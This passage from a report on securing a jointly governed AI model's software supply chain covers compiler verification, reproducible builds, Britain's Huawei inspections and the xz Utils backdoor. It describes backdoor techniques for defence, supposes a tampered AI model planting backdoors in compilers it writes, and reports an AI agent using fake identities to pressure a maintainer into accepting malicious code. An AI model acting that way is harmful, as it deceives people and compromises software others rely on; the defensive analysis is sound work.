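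To fool B, A would have to plant a backdoor in B's trusted compiler beforehand, with exactly the same effect as the one in cA. Wheeler argues that this gives the defender an advantage, which is unusual in computer security. B can choose cT after A has delivered cA, and can use several compilers or write one and keep it secret. Because cT can be slow and needs to compile only one program, it can be simple enough for B to examine thoroughly. B could also use a compiler older than A's, which is unlikely to contain a trigger for it, but B would need a copy that nobody could have altered since. B can also rename variables and reorder independent statements in sP before compiling it, so a trigger that looks for particular lines will probably fail.

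A's best chance may be that the two compilers share an ancestor. Ideally, no version of the suspect compiler ever built any version of cT, including the earliest. GCC and Clang are the obvious pair for checking each other, but every compiler was first built with help from some earlier tool, so B would have to trace decades of that history.

DDC also gives an honest A a way to answer a false accusation, which opening more source code could not do. A can invite B or anyone else to rebuild the binary with any compiler that can handle the source. This is harder to resolve if B announces a mismatch but refuses to reveal its secret cT, because A then has only B's word for it. The agreement could require a state that alleges a mismatch to hand over its stage 2 and enough of its tools for the other side to repeat the result. B's compiler would then no longer be secret, and B would need a new one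 for the next check.

Wheeler expected that few people would run DDC themselves. He proposed that widely trusted organisations, such as government agencies, run it on important compilers and publish the hashes of corresponding source and binaries. He also suggested that governments could refuse to use a compiler for critical software unless the supplier gave them everything they needed for the check. Each rival state would need at least one trusted organisation to run it.

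A successful check does not cover later versions. An attacker could put a backdoor into the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the binary of version 3 can still contain the backdoor, and delegates who reviewed only versions 1 and 3 would find nothing. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. DDC would not catch it if the delegates used the source of version 2 as sP without reading it, because stage 1 would then also contain the backdoor. Wheeler's safest remedy is to run DDC on every release before compiling anything with it. New major versions of GCC and Clang are rare enough that two states could probably keep up.

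A match does not show that the source is harmless. If A writes a backdoor into sA, cA and stage 2 will both contain it and will still match. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which turned out in 2016 to be adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally catch behaviour like that. But it makes source review worthwhile, because after a successful check, B's reviewers would know that the source they had read corresponded to the compiler they were running.

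The check requires the source code of both the compiler and its parent, so it can't be used on NVIDIA's closed compilers. Among open compilers, it matters most for GCC and Clang, which compile themselves. B can rebuild XLA and torch.compile with a compiler that has already passed the check.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Each state still depends on the origin of its cT binary. The bootstrappable-builds movement tries to reduce this dependence by building every tool from source, beginning with a program small enough to check by hand. The Linux distribution GNU Guix and the separate live-bootstrap project both start from a seed program of a few hundred bytes.

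The seed only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, each pair standing for one byte, and writes those bytes to a file. It fits on a sheet of paper, and a patient reader with the processor's manual can work out what each instruction does.

The builder then uses the seed to produce a slightly more capable program, whose source is commented machine code in hexadecimal. This program lets later code refer to locations by name, so nobody has to count bytes. The builder next produces an assembler, which accepts short words in place of numeric instructions, and then a very simple compiler for part of the C language. The simple compiler builds GNU Mes, Mes builds tcc, tcc builds an old version of GCC, and that version builds newer ones.

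The two states may find this easier to accept than any existing compiler, because the seed belongs to neither of them. Delegates could review the seed together, take it home, run the whole chain on their own machines and compare the hashes of the resulting GCC binaries.

They would have a lot of source to review, because a backdoor in the source of any tool in the chain could pass into everything built after it. The seed also normally runs on a computer with an operating system already installed, and that system could interfere. Wheeler points to builder-hex0, a small operating-system kernel designed to avoid this problem. Its developers can now build a fuller kernel from hexadecimal code and use it to build a C compiler. The chain still doesn't cover the processor or its firmware.

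Guix announced a complete chain in 2023, and others are working on different starting points. Wheeler lists Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026). The title indicates that its starting point is the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. A shell is a much larger binary than a seed of a few hundred bytes, but several independent shells exist, so each state could choose its own, as it would its own cT.

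Bootstrapping reduces the number of binaries that people have to take on trust, and DDC can check the ones that remain, as the GNU Mes developers did with theirs.

### Compilers written by AI

DDC needs a second compiler that can compile the suspect compiler's source, and few may exist. AI could make new ones much cheaper. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000. The compiler, written in 100,000 lines of Rust, can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. At that price, B could order a dozen compilers after A had delivered cA, so A could not plant anything in them beforehand.

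However, they would have to be accurate enough. Regehr (2026) reports that this compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 randomly generated C programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. He did not consider it comparable to GCC or Clang. Random programs test rarely used features of the language, while a trusted compiler has to translate only one program correctly, and a mistake in translating it would most likely cause a false alarm. But a program as large as GCC also uses many rare features.

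Some of the compiler's other weaknesses matter less. *An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026) found that it handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting errors, which B could accept if sP is correct C. B could also accept its slow output. Language is a bigger obstacle, because GCC and Clang are now written mostly in C++ and this compiler reads only C. B could use it to check tcc, or a version of GCC from before the move to C++, and work forward from there.

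The compiler is also less independent than it looks. Claude had no internet access during the project, but GCC served as a reference during development. A test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, and if the kernel then failed, the fault was in the part the new compiler had compiled. The new compiler's own assembler and linker were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration, and the compiler uses GCC to compile a small part of the Linux start-up code on ordinary PCs. Its 100,000 lines of Rust must also be compiled, and the standard Rust compiler relies on LLVM, the same code base as Clang.

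If B suspects GCC, it cannot use GCC's assembler and linker for the check, because a backdoor there could affect both sides of the comparison. If B suspects Clang, it has the same problem with LLVM. Using GCC as a reference is less worrying. Claude used it only to learn whether a kernel worked, and it is hard to see how a backdoor hidden in GCC's binary could get into the Rust source.

The new compiler may also share an origin with GCC and Clang through training, since Claude had very probably learned from their published source. Chris Lattner, who created Clang, reviewed the new compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) and called it a "competent textbook implementation". Compilers that follow the same textbooks may share unintentional mistakes. But the new compiler could not have picked up a Thompson-style backdoor from the published source, because that source does not contain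 one.

B would have more reason to worry about the model that wrote the compiler. If a company in state A trained that model, A could have tampered with it so that it adds a backdoor whenever someone asks for a C compiler. No such case is known. B's reviewers could at least read the compiler's source, though 100,000 lines would take them a long time. Carlini himself is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified. B could reduce the risk by using its own model and asking for a much smaller compiler that handles only the program under test.

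Nobody appears to have published a DDC run with an AI-written compiler as cT. The compiler tcc would be a sensible first target because it is small and written in C, and Wheeler has published the data needed to repeat his check of it.

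## Rebuilding the software from source and comparing the results

Once both states accept a compiler binary, each can use it to build the open parts of the software stack from the same source on its own premises, then compare hashes with the other. If only A did the building, B would have to trust A's build machines. The SolarWinds intruders altered a product on a build machine while its source stayed clean. With two builds, anyone who tampers with the one in A has to make exactly the same change in B to avoid a mismatch.

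The comparison works only if two honest builds give the same file. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. The build environment includes the compiler, the other tools and the machine's settings. The definition lets the software's authors or distributors decide which of these must be the same. For a joint model, the two delegations would have to agree on this.

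### From a list of parts to matching hashes

The two delegations would work through five steps:

1. List every component in a software bill of materials, including the build tools and the dependencies of dependencies.
2. Record the hash of each component, and store a copy in each state.
3. Build everything in both states from the same written instructions, on clean machines with no network connection, so that the build cannot fetch anything that is not on the list.
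4. Compare the hashes of all the files produced.
5. Trace every difference to its cause, correct the source or the instructions, and build again.

Since 2021, the US government has asked for bills of materials for the software it uses, but Levsen points out that it only recommends reproducible builds. Unless someone rebuilds the software, a bill of materials is only the supplier's claim about what went into the product.

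The delegates should list commit hashes instead of version numbers, because the hash of a commit always refers to the same source. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild, on thousands of Python packages. The tools chose different commits for version 1.5.2 of a package called freezegun. Macaron chose the commit that had started the release process, just before the developers raised the version number, so it built version 1.5.1. Developers can also move a version label to different source later.

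If all the hashes match in step 4, neither state changed the software while building it. The match doesn't show that the compiler or the source code is safe. The compiler needs its own check by DDC. The source code can also be compromised before the build, as it was in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool whose released source contained a backdoor.

### The wrong torchtriton

The delegates would want fixed software versions even without an attacker, because PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or even individual commits (*Reproducibility*, 2026). Without fixed versions, an attacker can also substitute one package for another.

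PyTorch publishes a test version of its framework every night. In December 2022, these nightly versions depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The installer checked both places and installed the public package, so the attacker didn't have to break into any of PyTorch's systems. Dietrich and White call this dependency confusion.

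Requiring a particular version number would have been weak protection, since attackers can give their packages any number. A lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, can also list the hashes. An installer that checked them would have rejected the fake torchtriton because its contents were different. A build machine with no network connection could not have reached PyPI at all.

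Recording hashes does not help if the official file is already bad when the delegates record its hash. Dietrich and White mention ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. Attackers hijacked the automated process that builds its releases and added a cryptocurrency miner to the published files. A lock file made that day would have listed the malicious file's hash as the correct one. A separate build from the project's source would have produced a different file and exposed the change.

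### Why honest builds differ

Levsen's slide on the common causes of differences between builds emphasizes timestamps, then lists build paths and "all the rest". *They don't care about this* (2026) lists timestamps, build paths and archive metadata, and *Lila* (2026) adds file systems and compilers that do not always give the same output. The table includes these and a few other causes that matter for a large numerical program.

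| Cause | What goes wrong | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The program stores the date and time of its own build | Give all the tools one agreed date, through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Time zone | Two machines write the same moment as different local times | Set the same time zone on both |
| Build paths | The compiler copies the name of the source folder into the binary | Use the same folder name, or have the compiler remove it |
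| File order | Two file systems list the same files in a different order, and the linker joins them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Archive metadata | An archive records who owns each file and when it last changed | Write fixed values |
| Parallel builds | Several jobs run at once, and the result depends on which finishes first | Correct the build instructions so that each job waits for what it needs, or run one job at a time |
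| Processor-specific tuning | The build detects the local processor and uses instructions that other models lack | Name one target processor for both builds |
| Varying compiler output | The compiler makes an arbitrary choice differently on each run | Fix the compiler, or set its random seed |

Most of these fixes have few drawbacks, but running one job at a time would make a build as large as PyTorch's very slow, so it would be better to find the faulty instruction. Tuning for a single processor can also make the software run more slowly. Some libraries avoid this by including code for several processors and choosing which version to run when the program starts. The two states' binaries will then match, but different machines may still run different code from the same file.

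Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that grew out of Debian, maintains tools for finding why builds differ. Its diffoscope program unpacks two files, along with any archives inside them, and shows where they differ. Another program, disorderfs, deliberately changes the order in which files are listed, so that a build that depends on the order fails during testing. In July 2026 the project's volunteers recorded a font tool whose output varied with the time zone, and packages that had installed their own build logs.

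Nearly all such differences are harmless, but Levsen notes on his slide that there might be backdoors somewhere among "all the rest". A looser standard, semantic reproducibility, accepts two different files as long as they behave identically, but no program can decide this in every case. Dietrich and White therefore use a tool that removes known harmless differences, such as the version of the packaging software, compares what remains, and records every rule it applied. Attackers can try to exploit any rule for ignoring differences, so Dietrich and White also had to stop them from forging the labels that the tool relies on. If two rival states insist on identical files, they don't have to argue over which differences are harmless.

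### How much software already rebuilds identically

Debian is a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of programs. In May 2026, Levsen reported on a service that tries to recreate the binaries Debian distributes, using a record of the tools used to build each one. For ordinary 64-bit PCs, 97.2% of packages came out identical in forky, the version then in development, and 95.6% in trixie, the current stable version. The rate for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%. Just 15 source packages caused the shortfall, so a few fixes could raise the rate considerably, but security updates are the ones delegates would most want to install quickly.

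An older service builds each package twice under different conditions to test whether the differences change the result. It doesn't test whether Debian's published binary is genuine. Reproducible Builds reports that 96.5% of the 37,686 source packages in Debian's trixie release pass this test.

A real installation needs far fewer packages than the archive contains. In Levsen's example, 60 of the 2,268 packages on a machine were not reproducible. Two delegations could plausibly examine those 60 one by one and fix, replace or remove them.

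Debian's volunteers have been working on reproducibility for more than ten years and have fixed 4,347 related bugs. Levsen considers the remaining few per cent "a political decision and nothing technical". Rudra (2026) reports in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* that Debian began blocking unreproducible packages from its testing branch on 9 May 2026. The headline overstates this a little. Levsen explains that the block applies to new packages and to those that used to be reproducible, and that the release team can grant exceptions. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

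Anyone can run the rebuilding service. Levsen knows of five or six installations for Debian and calls for more, asking, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Each state could run its own installation.

Builds can also become harder to reproduce over time. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Nanni and colleagues of F-Droid, which distributes open-source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical to the originals, so roughly one version in five no longer gave the original file. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds, which is a good reason for each state to store its own copies of everything on the list. Otherwise a state that wanted to check an old accusation might be unable to repeat the build.

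There is less evidence on PyTorch itself. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* records that Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 passed the older test on 15 March 2025. This suggests that much of the framework can be rebuilt identically, but version 2.6 is eight minor versions behind 2.14, and the test covered Debian's package, not PyTorch's official binaries. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the official GPU binaries, which rely on closed NVIDIA libraries that outsiders cannot build from source.

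PyTorch's Python dependencies look worse at first. Dietrich and White tested two rebuilding tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild, on popular packages from PyPI. They started with 12,180 releases and excluded 1,731 that contained compiled parts, which neither tool can build, so their figures do not cover packages like PyTorch. Macaron built 68.0% of the remaining 10,449 releases, but only 15.4% of those it built were identical to the files on PyPI. OSS Rebuild built 56.5%, of which 19.1% were identical.

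These low rates mostly reflect poor records. Debian builds packages on its own machines and records which tools it used, whereas PyPI's package information rarely includes enough to repeat a build. Most of the differences were in descriptive files. One names the packaging tool and its version, and another contains a hash of every other file, so any small difference appears twice. After the researchers' tool removed the harmless differences, 60.2% of Macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published files, counting only those where the source also matched.

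The two states could take the source of each dependency, agree on the packaging tool and its version, and compare A's build with B's, without having to match PyPI's files. That should be much easier than reconstructing how an unknown volunteer built a package, though it would still fail for packages whose source or build tools the delegates could not find.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

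The closest real case of one state inspecting software from a rival's supplier involved telephone networks. In November 2010, Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest telecoms equipment makers, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It opened the centre under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risks of using Huawei's products in critical networks.

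The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes an unusual mix of Huawei and British control. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, typically after six months. When the centre moved to a new building that year, British officials had to approve the building's security, and Huawei's headquarters had to approve it as a place to keep all the company's source code.

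The board that oversaw the centre was set up in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters. The board's members agreed its reports unanimously, although the reports were often damning about Huawei. This is some evidence that people with opposing interests can agree on technical findings, at least when one side wants to keep selling to the other.

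In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. It aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. That would be too slow for a joint model's software stack, because PyTorch alone would have about fourteen new versions in that time.

The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national importance, it could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected its networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) confirms that this happened in 2019. Rival states sharing a model would need a firmer rule, because both would be running the same faulty software and a state that kept a flaw to itself could use it against the other.

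### Did the source match the equipment?

The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but that told them little about British networks unless the equipment ran binaries built from the same code. They needed to show that a binary built from source in Banbury was equivalent to the one Huawei had released in China. The board called this binary equivalence. The two binaries did not have to be identical, but any differences had to be easy to explain.

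The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the source. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised complete code and build environments in December 2016 and appears to have delivered complete code since 2017.

Once the centre had the full source, the problem was Huawei's build process. Huawei's developers built their products on virtual machines that still contained code and other leftovers from earlier builds. They had installed some tools several times, and other tools were long out of support. Some compilers produced varying output, and some optimised the program differently depending on the machine's settings. The centre could not easily recreate many of these environments. It had described many of the faults in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings.

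By early 2018, one broadband product had a repeatable build. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. Huawei supplied binaries for three more trial products during 2018, but the centre, by then open for eight years, had not finished checking them by the end of the year. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks.

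Results improved after that. The centre verified equivalence for eight product builds in 2019, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records eight builds that met the requirement during 2020. Huawei committed to achieving equivalence for all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. In its report on 2019, however, the board noted that each success was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of how Huawei built software, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last.

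Huawei also supplied different versions to different customers. In 2019, four British operators were running five versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they belonged to a single global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and could not use inspections in other countries. The two states could avoid this problem by allowing only one approved binary of each component, with the same hash in both places.

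### Seventy copies of one library

The inspectors found that Huawei did not have a reliable list of what its products contained. They looked at OpenSSL, an open-source library for encrypted communication, in the software of a 4G base station. One version of that software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. A later version had six complete copies and 17 partial ones. But it still contained fragments from ten releases, files that Huawei had modified, and code that appeared to have ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

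A bill of materials that listed "OpenSSL" once would have missed nearly all of this. To make a useful list, the delegates would have to search the source for copied and altered code, as well as collecting the names each program declares.

Huawei also used another company's old operating system in products meant to last well beyond 2020, when normal support for the system was due to end. Fixing this sometimes meant replacing hardware. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter to deal with.

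Even the source code could mislead a reviewer. Huawei had told its programmers to use memory-copying functions that check whether the destination has enough room. In some places they had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one and ignored the size limit. A reviewer who saw that name elsewhere in the code would have assumed the size was checked. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

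### Why the board gave only "limited assurance"

In its 2019 and 2020 reports, the HCSEC Oversight Board said it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The NCSC had found serious and systematic defects in the company's engineering and had seen no credible plan to correct them. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on reform, but the NCSC regarded this as a budget for activities Huawei had yet to specify. Even the limited assurance depended on the centre's work, which helped Britain understand the defects fairly well and, in an emergency, tell Huawei what to fix. In 2020 the board reported progress on particular faults but no overall improvement in quality.

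The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects, and it warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The inspectors had found several hundred faults, and this judgement doesn't rule out that one of them was deliberate. A hostile service that already had access to Huawei's products might not have needed to plant anything.

If their builds were as untidy as Huawei's, the two states would have many unexplained differences to argue over, so they should fix the build process before they put the model into use. Reproducible builds would let both sides discuss the same code, though, as the board stressed, they would not make that code any better.

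### Inspection in one direction

Britain inspected Huawei without being inspected in return. Huawei accepted this because it wanted to sell equipment to British operators, and Britain could restrict those sales. Neither state governing a joint model would be the other's customer in this way. Each would have to open its own contributions to the other's inspectors, and its main sanction against the other would be to stop using the model.

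Even with so much leverage, Britain did not always control what the centre examined. The board insisted that the NCSC alone should choose the products, but in 2020 a contractual matter arising from uncertainty about a new telecoms security law limited that choice. A joint agreement would need to settle who chooses what to inspect, and it would probably need to let each state choose without the other's consent.

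American sanctions caused more disruption. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre, so the inspectors had trouble obtaining some of their testing tools. Huawei began replacing American components in its products, and the centre then had to spend more effort analysing hardware. On 1 November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the list. A third state could disrupt a joint model's inspections in the same way if it controlled the supply of chips or analysis tools.

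After the US tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC feared that neither it nor the centre could provide enough assurance for some of Huawei's future products. That July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC expected far fewer new products to reach the centre as a result, though in June 2021 it still considered the centre essential for the equipment already in use. The centre's fate since then is unclear.

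## Reviewing source changes and the people who make them

Huawei's code came from one company with a British business to protect, but most of the open code in a joint model's software stack comes from people unknown to either state. PyTorch's record of changes identifies its hundreds of contributors by little more than a name and an email address. In 2024 such a contributor put the backdoor into XZ Utils, after more than two years of useful work on the project.

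### How Jia Tan gained control

Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, largely alone and without pay. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, or proposed change, on 29 October 2021. It was harmless, as was a second patch a month later that fixed an apparent obstacle to reproducible builds. More followed, and Collin began adding them to the project.

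In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, someone called Dennis Ens joined in. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

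Many of the email addresses behind the complaints have never turned up elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they probably belonged to sock puppets, false identities invented to pressure Collin. Przymus and Durieux (2025) agree in *Wolves in the Repository*, though they found no direct link between the accounts.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes without Collin's help, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits and the project's emails and discussions. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which require little expertise and attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions, and moved the project to the hosting site GitHub under an organisation Jia Tan had created. Only eight commits, all from 2024, contained malicious code. Przymus and Durieux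 argue that until then a maintainer would have struggled to tell the attacker from an enthusiastic volunteer.

### From file compression to remote login

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to other machines over a network. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils, but some Linux distributions had made a change that connected the two.

On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts the other services, which can notify it when they are ready. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had altered OpenSSH, the login server, to send this notice through systemd's library, libsystemd. Some of that library's other functions needed liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils. Starting the login server therefore loaded liblzma into the same process, where its code could alter the server's memory. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this change, so the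 attack could not reach their login servers by this route.

The malicious code had to run before the system locked the table that the login server uses to find functions in other libraries. It did so through a feature called ifunc, which lets a library hold several versions of a function and run a little of its own code at start-up to pick the fastest one for the processor. The backdoor used this start-up code to replace a function that the server calls when it checks a visitor's cryptographic key. Anyone who held the attacker's private key could then hide a command in a login attempt, and the server would run it before verifying who had sent it.

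XZ Utils had adopted ifunc in June 2023 for a promised small increase in speed. The patches came from a Hans Jansen, and Collin reworked the final one himself. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were an honest improvement. Cox points out that Jansen returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the version with the backdoor, and that he has no other presence on the internet.

A joint model's framework would also load many libraries into one process, where they would share memory with the model's weights. Even a library that compresses logs or reads images could therefore change the model's answers, and reviewers should not skip a library because its purpose sounds harmless.

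### The release archive and the repository

Open-source projects usually publish their code in two forms. The repository holds the source and the history of every change. The release archive is a single file that a maintainer prepares for each new version. For programs in C, the archive often includes build scripts that the maintainer has generated, so that users don't need the tools that generate them. It is therefore normal for an archive to contain files that aren't in the repository, and they don't arouse suspicion.

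The attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive, and neither part worked without the other. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the compiled malicious code to the repository, inside files that looked like samples for testing the decompressor. According to a note written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of these samples by hand and no source code for them existed. The instructions for extracting the code and linking it into liblzma were only in the release archive, in an altered copy of a standard build script.

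Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), which Collin wrote under his username, confirms that Jia Tan made and signed both archives. The signatures were genuine, so anyone who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

### A slow login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins to his Debian test systems were using a surprising amount of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 with the new one. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected Debian's packaging, then traced the problem to the release archives from XZ Utils itself. He warned the distributions privately on 28 March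 and the public the next day.

Reports of the Valgrind errors also began to come from Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a change and claimed it fixed them. A day later, Jia Tan actually fixed them by replacing the two test files that held the malicious code, saying the new files would be easier to reproduce.

By the time of Freund's warning, the bad versions had reached Debian's development branches, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The backdoor could have spread much further, since nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

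Freund, who does not consider himself a security researcher, found the backdoor because it was slow and caused memory errors, not because he was reviewing code. A better-made backdoor might have shown neither symptom.

### Who was behind the name?

Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that the attacker "has never been identified". People have still drawn conflicting conclusions from the public record.

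Each commit records a time zone. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) counts 690 commits by Jia Tan, of which 676 carried the time zone that covers China. The other 14 were two hours ahead of universal time in winter and three in summer, which led Colomar to suspect Israel. But Finland keeps the same time, and Collin, who is Finnish, had committed some of Jia Tan's changes himself, including the two from February 2024 that Colomar found most suspicious.

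Bachmeyer (2024), in *Re: Analysis on who is Jia Tan*, replied that anyone can set a false time zone and that the attacker might have chosen one to implicate a country already under suspicion. He looked at working hours because they are harder to fake. About 85% of the commits fell between noon and 5 p.m. universal time, or 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China. He thought the pattern suggested an office that closed at 5 p.m. universal time, though he presented this as unfinished work. The Australian outlet The Nightly has since reported on chat messages in which a Chinese citizen appeared to boast of the attack, but no public evidence has settled who was behind it.

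If reviewers found a similar backdoor in a joint model's software, each state could cite only the clues that pointed to the other. The agreement should therefore let the delegates remove the code and inspect everything else from the same contributor before anyone decides who was responsible.

### Which checks would have caught it

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) divides the attack into stages and considers defences for each. Two states could apply at least four checks relevant to this case.

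The most direct check is to compare the release archive with the repository. A simple list of differences would have been long and mostly harmless, but a reviewer who generated the build scripts from the repository and compared them with those in the archive would have found the altered script. Ignoring the archive and building from the repository, as Arch Linux began to do on 28 March, is simpler still. The malicious code would still have been in the test files, but nothing would have extracted it.

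Reviewers could also have questioned the test files. Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. Jia Tan replaced them in March and wrote that a fixed random seed would make them reproducible. A reviewer could then have asked for the seed and the generating program and tried to produce the same files.

Removing unneeded dependencies would have blocked the route to OpenSSH. On 29 February, five days after the release of 5.6.0, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, but it had not yet reached most users. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack, and he reports speculation that it made the attacker hurry.

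Waiting would have helped as well. Version 5.6.0 was public for 34 days before Freund's announcement, so a state that adopted new releases only after two months would never have run it. Waiting works when other people use the same software and notice faults. If a backdoor acted only on the joint model, outsiders could not notice it, however long the delegates waited. Waiting also delays fixes for real flaws.

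DDC would not have caught the backdoor, because it would only have confirmed that the compiler correctly translated what it received. Rebuilding from the released archive would not have helped either. If both states had followed the same instructions for building a Debian package, they would have produced the same backdoored library, with matching hashes. Freund found that the altered script did nothing outside a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the format that Fedora and Red Hat use), so two states that built the library in different ways might have seen a mismatch, but only by luck.

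### Other routes to the same end

Other projects have faced pressure like that on Collin. In *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, Solar Designer (2024) relays a warning from the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The foundation had received emails under several names asking it to make the senders maintainers of a popular project to which they had contributed little. It refused, then noticed a similar pattern in two projects it did not host.

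Source review offers no protection if attackers hijack the release process, as they did with ultralytics, or the delivery of an update. In 2025 attackers broke into the company hosting the text editor Notepad++ and redirected some users' update requests to a server with a malicious installer. According to The Hacker News' *Notepad++ Hosting Breach Attributed to China-Linked Lotus Blossom Hacking Group* (2026), the redirections began in June and the attackers kept access until 2 December. The security company Rapid7 attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to a group with links to China. Most users received the genuine update. A state that controlled part of the network could target a rival delegation's downloads in the same way, but the two delegations would notice if they compared the hashes of their downloads.

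AI agents can now attempt this kind of deception too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) how an agent in a cyber test used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Still, a campaign like the one against Collin may no longer need people to run it.

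### A review procedure for two states

The procedure below is inferred from these cases. No pair of states is known to have used it.

1. **Cut the dependencies.** For each library, the delegates write down what the joint model needs it for, and remove it if they can't give a reason. Where the model needs only a small part of a library, they write that part themselves. OpenSSH's developers did this after the attack, according to Solar Designer, by writing their own code to notify systemd.
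2. **Fetch the source twice.** Each state downloads the same commit from the repository, and the two compare hashes. They generate any build scripts themselves and never use release archives.
3. **Remove what the build doesn't need.** Test samples go to a separate machine for testing. Any binary file that must remain needs a program that generates it, and both states run that program.
4. **Read every difference.** One reviewer from each state reads every line that has changed since the last approved version, and both must approve it.
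5. **Record the provenance.** The record for each change holds its author, commit hash and reviewers, along with both reviewers' signatures.
6. **Rebuild and compare.** Both states build the approved source and compare the results before anyone installs them.

The third step should remove the test files from the build machine rather than leave them there unread. The xz script took its code from the test directory, so it would have had nothing to extract on a machine without that directory.

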